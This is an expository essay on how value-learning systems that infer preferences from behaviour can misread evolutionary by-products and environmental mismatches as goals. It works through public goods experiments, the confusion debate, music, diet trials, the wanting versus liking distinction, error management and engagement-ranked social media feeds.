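Some of what people do has no aim, unlike a worm's movement toward 20°C, and is a by-product of how they are built. Around a quarter of people sneeze when they step into bright sunlight, probably because nerve signals from the eyes spill over into the pathway that triggers sneezing. If a woman sneezes on 90% of sunny mornings, a learner that treats her as Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 will infer that sneezing is worth about 2.2 more to her than not sneezing, the same figure it inferred for the smoker's cigarettes.

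An engineer would notice this and leave reflexes out of the data. The error is harder to spot when the by-product is a decision. A by-product that happens regularly doesn't look like random error, and if most people do it, it doesn't look like a personal quirk either. If people give something up for it, it looks even more like a goal, because people usually want the things they make sacrifices for. Biologists reason similarly about traits, since selection tends to remove a trait that has drawbacks but no benefit. So the learner gives the by-product its own reward term, and an assistant that uses the result will try to provide more of it.

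### Paying for other people's gain

The best-studied candidate is giving money to strangers in laboratory games. In a standard public goods game, an experimenter gives four people 20 tokens each, which they exchange for cash at the end. Every token a player puts into a shared project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, including her, and she keeps whatever she doesn't put in. In the one-shot anonymous version, they play once and never learn who gave what, so a generous player can't earn favours or a good name.

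Contributing a token costs the giver 0.6, because she gets 0.4 back. The other three get 1.2 between them. A player who wanted only money would contribute nothing, whatever the others did. If she contributes on purpose, a learner has to find something that she gets in return, and the obvious candidate is the others' gain. Let *w* be the value she places on a token in someone else's hands, compared with one in her own. Contributing makes sense only if

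1.2*w* − 0.6 ≥ 0,

so *w* is at least 0.5. An assistant that believed this would give away $60 of her money whenever doing so brought strangers more than $120.

In 2001 Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr asked players how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three players, from 0 to 20. About half were "conditional cooperators", who roughly matched the others' contributions. *Conditional cooperation* (2016), a blog post by an experimental economist, notes that many later experiments have found the same.

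A constant *w* can't explain matching, since it makes contributing worthwhile either always or never. The learner therefore needs a term for fairness. A player loses 0.6 tokens for each token she contributes, and each of the others gains 0.4, so her lead over each of them falls by 1. If she keeps contributing until she has matched them, being a token ahead of everyone must bother her at least as much as losing 0.6 tokens. The learner's reward function now includes a concern for equality, with an estimate of how many tokens she would give up for it.

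### The same game with computers

The biologists Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West doubted that players were paying for anything of the kind. In an experiment published in 2013 and described in their 2022 paper, *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, they showed some players a virtual black box that took coins and paid out uncertain amounts. They didn't mention other people, but the box connected the players in a public goods game. Average contributions started at around 40–50% and fell to about 15% by the last of 16 rounds, much as they did when players knew they were in a group.

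Someone who picked amounts at random would contribute half of her tokens on average. The most profitable contribution is zero, the lowest possible, so every mistake looks like generosity. Experimenters can make contributing everything the most profitable choice by returning more than 1 token to the contributor for each token she puts in. Selfish and generous players should then both contribute everything, but Burton-Chellew and West report that many people hold tokens back at first and contribute somewhat more with experience. If the return is 1.6, a player who holds back a token loses 0.6, and the other three players lose 4.8 in total. A learner that assumed this choice reflected her preferences would infer a *w* of −0.125 or lower, meaning that she would give up some of her own earnings to make strangers worse off.

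In 2016 Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and West returned to the one-shot game, using the instructions from Fischbacher's team. They also told each player, "You are the only real person in the group." A computer would pick the other three contributions at random, and nobody else would receive any money. About half of the players were still conditional cooperators, according to *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*, and they were more likely than players who gave nothing to misunderstand the game. Burton-Chellew said in Oxford University's press release, *New experiments challenge economic game assumptions* (2016), that many of them appeared to think generosity would make them money.

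The two earliest experiments to combine Fischbacher's method with computer players had only 40 and 72 participants. Burton-Chellew and two colleagues ran a much larger one with 845 people in Lausanne, who played once with humans and once with computers (*The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, 2022). They contributed 6.8 tokens on average with humans and 6.0 with computers. Conditional cooperators made up 76% of participants with humans and 69% with computers. Only 61 people, or 7%, cooperated conditionally with humans and contributed nothing with computers.

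Suppose a learner treats all 845 players as Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 per token and fits a single *w* to their average. It gets *w* ≈ 0.42 for the games with humans, a little below 0.5 because it now attributes some of the giving to error, and *w* ≈ 0.40 for the games with computers. It would infer that people care almost as much about money going to computers, which can't spend it, as about money going to other people. If it assumes β ≈ 0.15 instead, it can reproduce the 6.8 tokens with *w* = 0, which would mean the players are selfish and careless. Carelessness alone doesn't explain why the players matched one another, but a selfish player would also match the others if she wrongly believed that her best contribution depended on theirs.

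In an article for general readers, Burton-Chellew found it odd that behavioural economists, who had shown how often people make choices that harm themselves, stopped using this explanation for social choices. Many still assumed that people are rational, stopped assuming that they are selfish, and concluded that people prefer to be altruistic. Standard IRL would draw the same conclusion from these data.

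Confusion about complicated rules can't explain everything, though. In *Social Preferences and Cooperation in Simple Social Dilemma Games*, Cox, Karam and Murphy (2017) used a single prisoner's dilemma, printed as a small table of payoffs. Two players who cooperated got £5 each, and two who defected got £1 each. If only one defected, that player got £7 and the other got nothing. When the partner was another person in the room, 12 of 44 players cooperated. Another 49 played against a choice someone had made in an earlier session, knowing that this person would gain nothing from the new game, and 11 of them cooperated. Cox and colleagues concede that they would have needed at least 1,000 people in each group to reliably detect a difference this small. Still, more than a fifth of the second group gave up money without benefiting anyone, in a game that is fairly hard to misunderstand.

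### The case against confusion

The economist Colin Camerer replied to the 2013 experiment that same year in *Experimental, cultural, and neural evidence of deliberate prosociality*. He argued that people often help others on purpose, citing evidence from other experiments, other cultures and the brain.

Some of these other experiments leave little room for confusion. In a dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum of money to give another. In 2011, Christoph Engel reviewed more than a hundred papers on the game and found that people gave away about 28% on average. They can hardly have thought this would make them richer, but how much they cared about the other player is less clear. When John List let players take money as well as give it, far fewer of them gave anything, so some people may give because the experimenter seems to expect it. A learner trained only on the version without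 taking would overestimate those people's *w*.

Herbert Gintis, another economist, told Live Science that the 2013 study didn't rule out a social norm of generosity. He pointed out that people usually give more if they hear how their money will help, for example after a flood. He said they would give nothing to get extra cigarettes for someone in jail for rape and murder. If he is right, people's concern for others depends heavily on who those others are, and a *w* estimated from games between anonymous students wouldn't apply to flood victims or to the prisoner.

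*Conditional cooperation* makes a more direct objection to the experiments with computers. Burton-Chellew's team had to assume that players misunderstood the public goods game but understood that they were playing with computers. People meet public goods problems all the time, whereas cooperating with a computer is very odd, so players may have understood the game and ignored what they were told about the computers. The author's own research had found that conditional cooperators respond to changes in incentives. He would have expected players to change their behavior at least a little if they had taken in that nobody else would benefit, and he was suspicious because they didn't.

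The Lausanne experiment answers part of this. The players had to click a button to confirm that they were in a group with only the computer, and everyone played both versions, which made the contrast hard to miss. Their contributions fell by only 12%. The paper also considers whether people have a strong instinct to cooperate, inborn or learned, that misfires with computers. If so, it argues, the instinct could equally misfire with anonymous strangers in a laboratory, and researchers can't treat giving to humans as a considered choice and identical giving to computers as a reflex.

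The most prominent recent challenge came from Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*. They gave players more training and required them to answer a quiz correctly before starting. After this training, people contributed significantly more when playing with humans than with computers, and the mix of player types also differed. They concluded that concern for others plays a crucial role when people play with people, and suggested that those who still gave to computers were mainly following social norms.

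Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, replied that many of the trained players were still confused. Wang and colleagues had asked how much someone should contribute to maximize her own benefit, given that the others had contributed 30 in total, and at most 4% got this wrong. But 74% of players in one of the experiments got the question from the 2016 study wrong, which asked whether the most profitable contribution depends on what the others contribute. Strømland and colleagues think this question identifies people who believe their own choice can influence the others in the same round. They also cite an experiment with 2,042 participants in which about 40% failed a question much like Wang's, even after passing a quiz.

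The two questions may not measure the same thing. *Conditional cooperation* had already objected that the 2016 question suits a game theory exam, and that people who answer "yes" often understand the game better than those who answer "no". This seems too generous to a wrong answer, but 74% is hard to believe as a measure of confusion when 96% of the same players could work out the most profitable choice in a concrete case. Some of them probably took "should" to be about fairness.

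Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) also criticized the Wang study in their letter *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*. In *Reply to Strømland et al*, Wang, Li and colleagues answered that experimenters should minimize confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation. This is sensible advice for designing an experiment, but a value learner can't follow it because most of the behaviour it learns from comes from people nobody has trained or quizzed.

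Other results are mixed. In one experiment, telling players which choices would earn them or their group the most made no detectable difference to what they gave. In another, about a quarter of players matched the others only when this raised the group's total earnings, which looks more like following a norm than like confusion. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) compared normal play with a version in which players had little information, and found that simple learning couldn't produce the usual decline in contributions. By contrast, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and West analysed 237 published games and found that contributions fell as they would expect if players were gradually learning to earn more. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods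 games*, more than half of the participants said they were trying to make as much money as they could.

*Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* found that higher returns didn't raise contributions when people played once, even though only 2.8% of participants reported not fully understanding the task. This is hard to explain with any fixed *w*. If the return per token rises from 0.4 to 0.8 in a group of four, contributing a token costs the giver only 0.2 and brings the others 2.4 in total. Anyone with a *w* above about 0.08 should then contribute, so many more people should give.

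The debate continues. William & Mary's *New study shows how — and why — cooperation declines over time* describes research in *Nature* in which cooperation fell and rebounded over many cycles. This counts against the simplest version of the confusion account, because players who had simply learned that contributing loses money shouldn't keep returning to it. But contributions also rebound after a restart when people knowingly play with computers, so a rebound doesn't prove goodwill.

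It seems likely that some players care about the others and many misjudge the game, but estimates of the proportions vary widely. The Lausanne experiment suggests that the presence of real people accounts for about an eighth of what players give. That estimate is probably too low if some players hardly noticed that computers had replaced the other people. The usual learner would attribute all of the giving to concern for others, which is almost certainly too much.

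### Generosity as a side effect of reciprocity

If people sometimes give to strangers on purpose, evolutionary biologists still have to explain why, since giving leaves the giver worse off without helping her relatives. They disagree about whether selection favoured this generosity because of its effects.

Ernst Fehr and Joseph Henrich argued in 2003 that strong reciprocity spread because groups with more of it did better than groups with less, with culture playing a large part. Strong reciprocity is a willingness to reward people who cooperate and punish people who cheat, even when this leaves the person worse off and they can expect nothing in return. Some critics thought it was a mistake made by minds that had evolved in small groups, where everyone met again. Fehr and Henrich answered that ancestral people also met strangers they might never see again, and that these meetings could be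 dangerous, so it would have been useful to tell the two situations apart. People seem able to do this, since they cooperate more in experiments when they know they will meet the same partner again.

Edward Hagen and Peter Hammerstein disputed this reading of the games in 2006. A player may believe the experimenter's promise that the game is anonymous and happens once, but the psychological mechanisms behind her decision evolved for encounters that were usually neither. On this view, giving in a one-shot game is a side effect of a rule suited to repeated meetings. People cooperate less in one-shot games, which shows that they adjust to the difference but not that they adjust fully.

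Andrew Delton and Max Krasnow, working with Tooby and Cosmides, showed in 2011 why selection might leave the adjustment incomplete. In their simulations, agents had only unreliable cues about whether they would meet a partner again. The agents evolved to cooperate even when they had correctly judged that a second meeting was unlikely.

Suppose a helper loses 1 and the person helped gains 3. If two people meet ten times and always help each other, each gains 20. Someone who takes the first favour without returning it gains 3, but her partner then refuses to deal with her again, so she ends up 17 worse off than if she had helped. If they meet only once, helping leaves her 1 worse off. When she is 90% sure that they will meet only once, helping still gains her 0.1 × 17 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.8 on average. She should refuse only if she is more than about 94% sure. Selection would therefore favour people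 who often help strangers they never see again, even though helping benefits them only when there are further meetings.

This account is attractive because it explains one-shot giving without assuming that people are confused or that such giving is itself beneficial. It would also explain why Cox's players cooperated even when no other person was involved, if the form of a social exchange is enough to trigger the rule. But the model assumes that people can't be certain an interaction is one-shot, and nobody knows how reliable the cues were for our ancestors.

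The accounts differ in what a learner should infer. If Fehr and Henrich are right, a player who matches the others may well want fair outcomes for strangers, and a fairness term describes her. If Delton's team is right, her generosity could be just as sincere, but the learner may be wrong about what motivates it. She might be moved by the person she is dealing with and the chance of getting on with them. She would then care much less about an assistant's secret transfers to people who will never know she exists, even though the learner's *w* is the same for every stranger.

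### Why people make music

Music resembles generosity in two ways. Anthropologists have found it in every society they have checked for it, and people spend years learning instruments that bring most of them no income. Suppose a woman plays the piano for an hour every evening with the door closed. A learner would give piano playing a large reward term, and some biologists would say that it had mistaken a by-product for a goal.

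In *How the Mind Works* (1997), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that music is a by-product of evolution and called it "auditory cheesecake". People evolved tastes for sweetness and fat, not for cheesecake itself, which combines both in larger doses than nature provides. Similarly, he suggested, music stimulates faculties that evolved for other purposes, including language, picking out separate sounds and recognizing emotional cries. He thought that if music disappeared, the rest of our way of life would hardly change.

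In 2021, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published two accounts of music as an adaptation. Samuel Mehr, Max Krasnow, Gregory Bryant and Edward Hagen argued that music evolved as a credible signal, one that is hard to fake. A group that sings and dances in time must have practised together, so its performance shows allies and rivals that its members can coordinate. A parent who sings to a baby shows that she is nearby and paying attention, because she can't easily sing while fighting or running. Patrick Savage and colleagues argued that music evolved through a long interaction between genes and culture because it strengthens social bonds. On their account, its effects on the people taking part matter more than what it shows to outsiders.

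The evidence doesn't clearly separate the three accounts. Babies relax when they hear lullabies from foreign cultures, as one would expect if singing to infants is an old signal, but a soothing voice might calm them anyway. In a study of adult education classes in England, people in singing classes grew close faster than people in craft or writing classes, though the other classes had caught up after seven months. The faster bonding fits the bonding account, but singing could also bring people together without having evolved to do so.

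The pianist shut the door because she wanted to play the piano, so a learner that took her goals from any of these accounts would probably serve her badly. It might conclude from Pinker's account that she wants to stimulate her hearing and emotions, and offer whatever does that most for the least practice. It might conclude from Mehr's that she wants other people to know how skilled or attentive she is, and start recording her for an audience. It might decide from Savage's that an hour alone at the piano is a poor substitute for company, and sign her up for a choir, which she might enjoy but which isn't what she wanted to do.

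Here the ordinary learner, which has no information about evolution and gives piano playing a reward of its own, comes closest to what she wants. It made the same inference about the sneeze, but she would happily take a pill that stopped her sneezing, whereas she looks forward to playing, chooses pieces, and would be upset if someone sold the piano. This is compatible with Pinker's theory, because a liking for music could be a by-product of other faculties and she could still want to play.

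### Dismissing a goal as a by-product

A learner designed to look out for by-products could therefore mistake a real goal for one. Suppose its designers had read about the experiments with computers and told it to ignore most giving between strangers. This might improve its conclusions about many of the Lausanne players, but it would probably be wrong about most of the 61 who cooperated with people and gave the computers nothing. They acted as someone who understood the game and cared about fairness would, and the learner would discount their generosity because other players were confused.

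The stakes can be much higher than a few tokens. Every year a few hundred people in the United States give a kidney to a stranger, and some never meet the recipient. Hospitals screen them for months to check that they understand the risks, so hardly any can be confused about who benefits. A biologist might explain their decision as a side effect of a disposition that evolved among neighbours who would one day return the favour, and she might be right. An assistant that took her explanation as a reason to cancel the operation would prevent something the donor had thought about for months and still wanted to do.

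## Goals misread when the environment has changed

Some behaviour that looks pointless or harmful today is an adaptation, not a by-product. Selection favoured it for an effect it no longer has. Sea turtles hatch at night and crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon. On an undeveloped beach that is the sea, but on a beach lined with hotels many hatchlings crawl inland towards the lights and die. A learner that watched only the hotel beach would infer that hatchlings want to reach the hotels.

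*A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* (Cofnas, 2016) defines a trait as mismatched when a change in the environment blocks or weakens its original effect. For a value learner, the important change is in the link between actions and their outcomes. Sea turtle hatchlings' habit of crawling towards light fits an environment where doing so led to water, but the learner interprets it by where it leads now.

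### A taste for sweet food

A woman chooses every day between a sweet food and a plainer one, and picks the sweet food 90% of the time. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she values the sweet food 2.2 more than the plainer one, the same gap as for the smoker's cigarettes. Suppose that sweet food was mostly ripe fruit in her ancestors' time and gave them 2.2 more units of nourishment than the alternative. The sweet food in her kitchen is mostly biscuits, and it gives her 1 unit less nourishment than the plainer food.

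Suppose also that the learner assumes she chooses food only for nourishment, and wants to know how much weight, *w*, she puts on it. It has to solve

*w* × (difference in nourishment) = 2.2.

With the old link, the difference is 2.2 and *w* is 1. With the present link, the difference is −1 and *w* is −2.2, so the learner infers that she wants to be badly nourished. An assistant that acted on this inference would look for the least nourishing groceries in the shop, including ones that aren't sweet.

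More generally, if an action's advantage in some outcome was Δ<sub>old</sub> when the behaviour evolved and is Δ<sub>now</sub> today, the learner infers

*w*<sub>inferred</sub> = *w* × Δ<sub>old</sub> / Δ<sub>now</sub>,

where *w* is the weight that would explain the behaviour under the old link. The inferred weight has the wrong sign whenever the advantage has turned into a disadvantage. It can also be far too large. If biscuits were still very slightly more nourishing than the alternative, by 0.1 units, the learner would put her weight on nourishment at 22 and might make her sacrifice almost anything else for a better diet.

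An obvious repair is to give sweetness a weight of its own. If the sweet food is 1 unit sweeter, the equation becomes

*w*<sub>sweet</sub> − *w*<sub>nourishment</sub> = 2.2.

This is one equation with two unknowns. A nourishment weight of 1 implies a sweetness weight of 3.2, and a nourishment weight of 5 implies 7.2. Even an absurd nourishment weight of −2.2 fits if the sweetness weight is 0. Watching her eat more biscuits won't help, because the two foods differ in the same way every time. The learner needs to see her make choices in which sweetness and nourishment vary separately, and she has to know which food is more nourishing.

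Using the old link can also give the wrong answer. It puts a weight of 1 on nourishment, which would explain the choice of an ancestor who ate in order to be nourished. But in Samuelson and Swinkels' model, people like certain foods for their own sake. The woman may simply like sweet things, in which case a large weight on sweetness is partly correct. That would still leave open what an assistant should do about a liking that now harms her.

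Mismatch resembles a false belief, like that of the walker who sets off for a noodle shop without knowing it has closed. But the walker would change her route if someone told her, whereas the woman may know exactly what is in a biscuit and still reach for it, because the outdated link is part of how her appetite works.

The old environment can also be a person's own childhood rather than the Stone Age. *Integrating evolutionary, developmental and physiological mismatch* describes developmental mismatch, in which a body or mind adjusts early in life to conditions that don't last. Someone who often went hungry as a child might overeat as an adult for this reason. This kind of mismatch would be much easier for a learner to check, since it could ask the person about her childhood.

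### Eating more of food that tastes about the same

Experiments on diet show how far the amount people eat can differ from how much they say they like the food. Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019), in *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, kept 20 adults in a hospital research ward for four weeks. The participants got two weeks of ultra-processed food, which consists mostly of industrial products made from cheap refined ingredients and additives, and two weeks of unprocessed food, in random order. The researchers matched the meals offered for calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, provided about twice as much as each person needed, and told everyone to eat as much or as little as they liked.

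People ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet, and they gained 0.9 kg on it and lost 0.9 kg on the other. Yet their ratings of how pleasant the meals were differed by only 4.8 points out of 100, which could easily be chance. The trial had so few participants that the true difference might be as large as 11 points, so it doesn't show that the diets were equally enjoyable. Still, a learner that measured enjoyment by calories eaten would have predicted a clearer difference.

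A learner that weighed the food would have reached the opposite conclusion. Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues (2025), in *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, reanalysed data on the solid food that Hall's participants ate at meals. All 20 ate more food by weight on the unprocessed diet, 57% more on average, while taking in 330 fewer calories a day. They filled up on fruit and vegetables. Brunstrom and colleagues suggest that people trade calories against vitamins and minerals, which is hard to reconcile with the popular idea that we evolved to want as many calories as we can get. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis*, another analysis of the same trial, also found that people are somewhat sensitive to the calories in rich meals.

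Part of the extra eating may have little to do with what people want. Hall's participants ate the ultra-processed meals faster, perhaps because the food was softer, and the food had about 85% more calories per gram, not counting drinks. The diet also had slightly less protein. Hall and colleagues calculate that this could explain at most half of the difference, if people keep eating until they have had enough protein. In *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025) gave 41 people two ultra-processed diets for two weeks each, one with textures that people eat quickly and one with textures that slow them down. They found that eating speed affected how much people ate. A learner that infers preferences from calories eaten would treat this effect as a preference, even though nobody has the goal of swallowing soft food quickly.

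Later trials give a less dramatic picture overall. In Japan, nine men ate about 814 more calories a day during a week of ultra-processed food, but in a Copenhagen trial with 43 men, calorie intake didn't differ significantly between the diets. *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (Dicken, Jassil and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison of complete diets, in which 55 adults in England had food delivered to their homes for eight weeks on each diet. Both diets followed official advice on healthy eating, and people lost weight on both, 2.06% of their body weight on minimally processed food and 1.05% on ultra-processed food. They rated the diets similarly overall, though they gave the minimally processed one lower marks for flavour and ease of preparation.

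Louie (2026), in *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence*, points out that nobody dropped out of the English trial while eating ultra-processed food, whereas 18% did while eating minimally processed food. Dropping out is also a choice, so a learner could take the difference as evidence that people preferred the ultra-processed diet, or that they were tired of cooking.

Louie also objects that these trials can't isolate processing, because the diets differed in many other ways. In the Copenhagen trial, for example, the ultra-processed food had about twenty times as much added sugar per calorie. Rutigliani, Balagtas and Mattes (2026) argue in *A Critical Review of the Science on "Highly" Processed Food Intake* that Hall's effect was probably temporary. Intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 calories each day, and if that had continued, the gap between the diets would have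 closed within another two weeks. But two weeks of data are weak support for assuming a linear decline would continue, especially as the gap in the second week of each diet was still 459 calories. The objection about processing also matters less for a value learner than for a health ministry, because whatever the cause, participants ate several hundred extra calories a day without reporting much extra enjoyment.

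### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge argues that wanting and liking come from partly separate brain processes. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018), liking is the pleasure of getting something, and "wanting", which he writes in quotation marks, is the pull of a reward or a reminder of it. He distinguishes both from the ordinary desire people have when they think about what would be good for them. People usually "want", like and desire the same things, but not always.

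Much of the evidence comes from rats. Like human babies, rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so researchers can measure pleasure without relying on the animal's choices. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes experiments that destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions. The rats stopped eating, drinking or seeking any reward, but they licked their lips as usual when experimenters put sugar solution in their mouths. In other experiments, stimulating the dopamine system made rats work harder for food and eat more of it, with no sign that they liked it more. An IRL method would infer that sugar was worth nothing to the first rats and that food had become more enjoyable to the second, and it would be wrong about their pleasure in both cases. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and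 ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* explains that researchers measure pleasure by facial reactions instead of food intake because intake also depends on motivation.

Studies of people also provide evidence. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, rate chocolate and milkshakes as highly as anyone else, even when they are apathetic about getting them. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They felt nothing from either and said both were worthless, but they still pressed the cocaine button more often. Some insisted they had sampled the two equally.

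Berridge also cites a study in which thirsty people poured and drank more of a fruit drink, and offered to pay more for it, after seeing happy faces flashed too briefly to notice. Their reported mood didn't change. Psychologists have had trouble replicating many such effects, so the cocaine result is more convincing.

Robinson and Berridge use the distinction to explain addiction. In vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system react more strongly to drugs and to anything associated with them. This heightened reaction can last for years after the person stops using drugs. "Wanting" grows while liking stays the same or falls. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* calls the result "irrational wants", in which the value that drives a decision far exceeds the value the person expects to get from it.

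This suggests another explanation of the smoker's 2.2. Robinson and Berridge mention nicotine as a drug that people take even though it often isn't strongly pleasurable. The smoker passes the kiosk every morning. If seeing it causes most of her urge to buy cigarettes, an assistant could suggest another route to work, and she would buy fewer without missing much enjoyment. If she buys them because she likes smoking, the detour would only inconvenience her.

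The theory has limits that its supporters acknowledge. Only 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and many people who misuse drugs when young stop by themselves, so a learner shouldn't assume that every drug user "wants" without liking. Edmund Rolls, another neuroscientist, doubts that wanting and liking are so separate in general. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* sets out his view that when genes specify a reward, they make an animal both work for it and feel good when it arrives. Doing both would be efficient, and for ordinary rewards such as fruit this may be roughly what happened. But purified cocaine acts directly on the dopamine system, and our ancestors never encountered it, so choices about cocaine are probably a worse guide to pleasure than choices about fruit.

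Hall's trial doesn't establish that people ate more on the ultra-processed diet because they "wanted" food that they didn't especially like. Participants reported similar hunger on both diets, and the softness of the food might account for much of the difference in intake without any change in "wanting".

### When one mistake costs more than the other

A person can also follow a good rule and still usually be wrong. *The Evolution of Cognitive Bias* (Haselton, Nettle and Andrews, 2005) discusses such cases using error management theory. When one kind of mistake does much more harm than another, selection favours people who often make the less harmful one.

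Imagine that someone hears a rustle in the grass, which might be a snake. Jumping back costs her 1 unit of effort, whether there is a snake or not, and a bite costs 100. Jumping is worthwhile if the chance of a snake, *p*, satisfies

100*p* > 1,

so she should jump whenever *p* is above 1%. If 2 rustles in 100 are snakes, someone who always jumps pays 100 units over those 100 rustles, and someone who never jumps pays 200. The jumper is wrong 98 times out of 100 and still does better.

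Now put her descendant in a city park where the chance of a snake is one in 100,000, and suppose that she jumps at 90% of rustles. A learner that assumes she knows the odds will look for a cost of being bitten, *C*, that makes this reasonable:

*C*/100,000 − 1 = 2.2, so *C* = 320,000.

With the old odds of 2%, the same calculation gives a cost of 160, so the learner has overestimated her aversion to snakes two thousandfold. If she asked for help planning a holiday, it might rule out every country with snakes, however much she wanted to go.

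The learner could instead decide that she overestimates the danger. That is more sensible but may also be wrong, since she might sincerely say that there are no snakes in the park. Ryan McKay and Charles Efferson argue in *The Subtleties of Error Management* (2010) that when one mistake is worse than another, even someone with accurate beliefs will act cautiously, so cautious behaviour isn't evidence of a biased belief. Her jump could come from a strong aversion, an exaggerated belief, or a reflex that involves neither.

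*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) lists several biases that researchers have explained this way, including avoiding people who aren't infectious. For instance, a man on a bus might move away from a passenger with a large birthmark because it triggers a response that protected his ancestors from disease. If he did this regularly, a learner would infer that he dislikes people with birthmarks. An assistant might then start choosing seats for him away from them, even though he might be ashamed to find out.

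Trazzi and Yampolskiy's list also includes men's tendency to overestimate women's sexual interest, which would help a man reproduce if missed opportunities reduced his chances more than rejections did. Researchers usually measure this bias by comparing men's estimates with what women say about their own intentions. Carin Perilloux and Robert Kurzban questioned this comparison in *Do Men Overperceive Women's Sexual Interest?* (2015). They found that women's estimates of other women's intentions were close to men's estimates, so women may be understating their own intentions. Other researchers have since defended the original finding. Until researchers agree on what women intend, they can't say how large men's error is, and a learner would need the same information to correct for it.

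### What a feed ranked by engagement assumes

Social media companies already infer what people want from their behaviour on a very large scale. A feed ranked by engagement shows users whatever they seem most likely to click on, like, share or answer. In code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply added 27 times as much to a post's score as a predicted like. If someone often wrote angry replies to politicians she despised, the ranking system therefore counted those replies as evidence that she wanted to see more of them.

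Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2025) checked such inferences against users' own opinions in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In early 2023 they collected posts from the feeds of about 800 Twitter users. The ranking system had chosen some of these posts, and the others were the latest from accounts the user followed. The users then said how each post made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

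Of the political posts the system chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% attacked the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% of the most recent political posts. Users said the chosen political posts made them feel worse about the other side, and they didn't prefer these posts to the recent ones. Over all topics, though, they slightly preferred the system's choices. Engagement is therefore some evidence of what people want, but it was misleading for political posts.

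Milli and colleagues also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted. This reduced the anger, but users may have seen less from people they disagreed with. A user might say she wants to hear only from her own side and later regret it.

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan explain how a company could make this mistake even if it cared only about its users' happiness. They model a user who sometimes decides deliberately whether to keep scrolling and sometimes carries on because the next post is hard to resist.

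In a simple version, each post takes a minute she could have spent on something else worth 1. The first ten posts are worth 2 each to her, so she gains 10 overall. Further posts are worth nothing to her, but she stops only when one fails to hold her attention. If each has an 80% chance of holding it, she will read 4 more on average and lose 4, for a net gain of 6. If the company raises that chance to 95%, she will read 19 more on average, so her average session grows from 14 posts to 29 and she ends up with a net loss of 9.

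The company could also have lengthened her sessions by finding more posts she values. With twenty good posts and the original 80% chance, she would read 24 on average and be 16 better off. Time spent on the site rises in both cases, so the company can't use it to tell which change helped her. In the bad case, a user who works out how sessions affect her may delete the app. The company would then see her engagement rise steadily and suddenly drop to zero.

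This model does not depend on evolution. Perhaps people pay close attention to attacks on rival groups because such news once mattered to their safety, and a feed can now supply it endlessly. But neither paper relies on that explanation, and users' answers would reveal the problem even if the explanation were false.

### Testing claims of mismatch

The mismatch formula requires a value for Δ<sub>old</sub>, the advantage that an action used to have, but nobody measured it at the time. Researchers reconstruct ancestral conditions from bones, tools, genes and studies of living hunter-gatherers. This evidence often contradicts popular assumptions, such as the assumption that sweet food was scarce. *Honey, Hadza, hunter-gatherers, and human evolution* (Marlowe et al., 2014) reported that honey makes up about 15% of the diet of the Hadza, who forage in Tanzania. Arctic foragers, however, had hardly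 any sweet food. Tooby and Cosmides account for this variety by defining a trait's ancestral environment as a statistical composite of the conditions that shaped it, which is reasonable but makes it harder to assign a value to Δ<sub>old</sub>. In the sweet-food example, halving the old advantage from 2.2 units of nourishment to 1.1 doubles the inferred weight on nourishment from 1 to 2.

Some predictions have failed. A common explanation for obesity is that people evolved for constant activity and now sit all day. If so, foragers should burn many more calories than people in Western countries. In *Hunter-Gatherer Energetics and Human Obesity* (2012), Herman Pontzer and colleagues measured this among 30 adult Hadza foragers. The Hadza were much more active, but after adjusting for body size, they burned about the same number of calories a day as Westerners. This counts against blaming obesity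 on inactivity, although food could still be responsible.

Another account is the geneticist James Neel's "thrifty gene" hypothesis of 1962, which proposed that famines favoured genes for storing energy efficiently, and that these genes now cause diabetes. Qasim Ayub and colleagues tested it in 2014 by examining 65 places in the genome linked to type 2 diabetes. Where they found signs of past selection, the favoured variants were protective about as often as they were harmful. Explanations based on processed food also face a problem, which Rutigliani and colleagues raise. Obesity among Americans rose from about 12% to almost 35% between 1980 and 2016, while the share of highly processed food in their diet hardly changed. But a constant share of a larger total would still be more processed food, so this evidence is weaker than it looks.

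Error management has had a similar setback. If fear is tuned to ancestral dangers, people should notice snakes and spiders faster than modern threats. But in Isabelle Blanchette's *Snakes, spiders, guns, and syringes* (2006), people found pictures of guns and syringes at least as quickly. They may have learned to watch for these modern threats. If so, learning could also explain part of the response to snakes, and a value learner couldn't assume that a strong fear reflects how likely a danger was in the ancestral environment.

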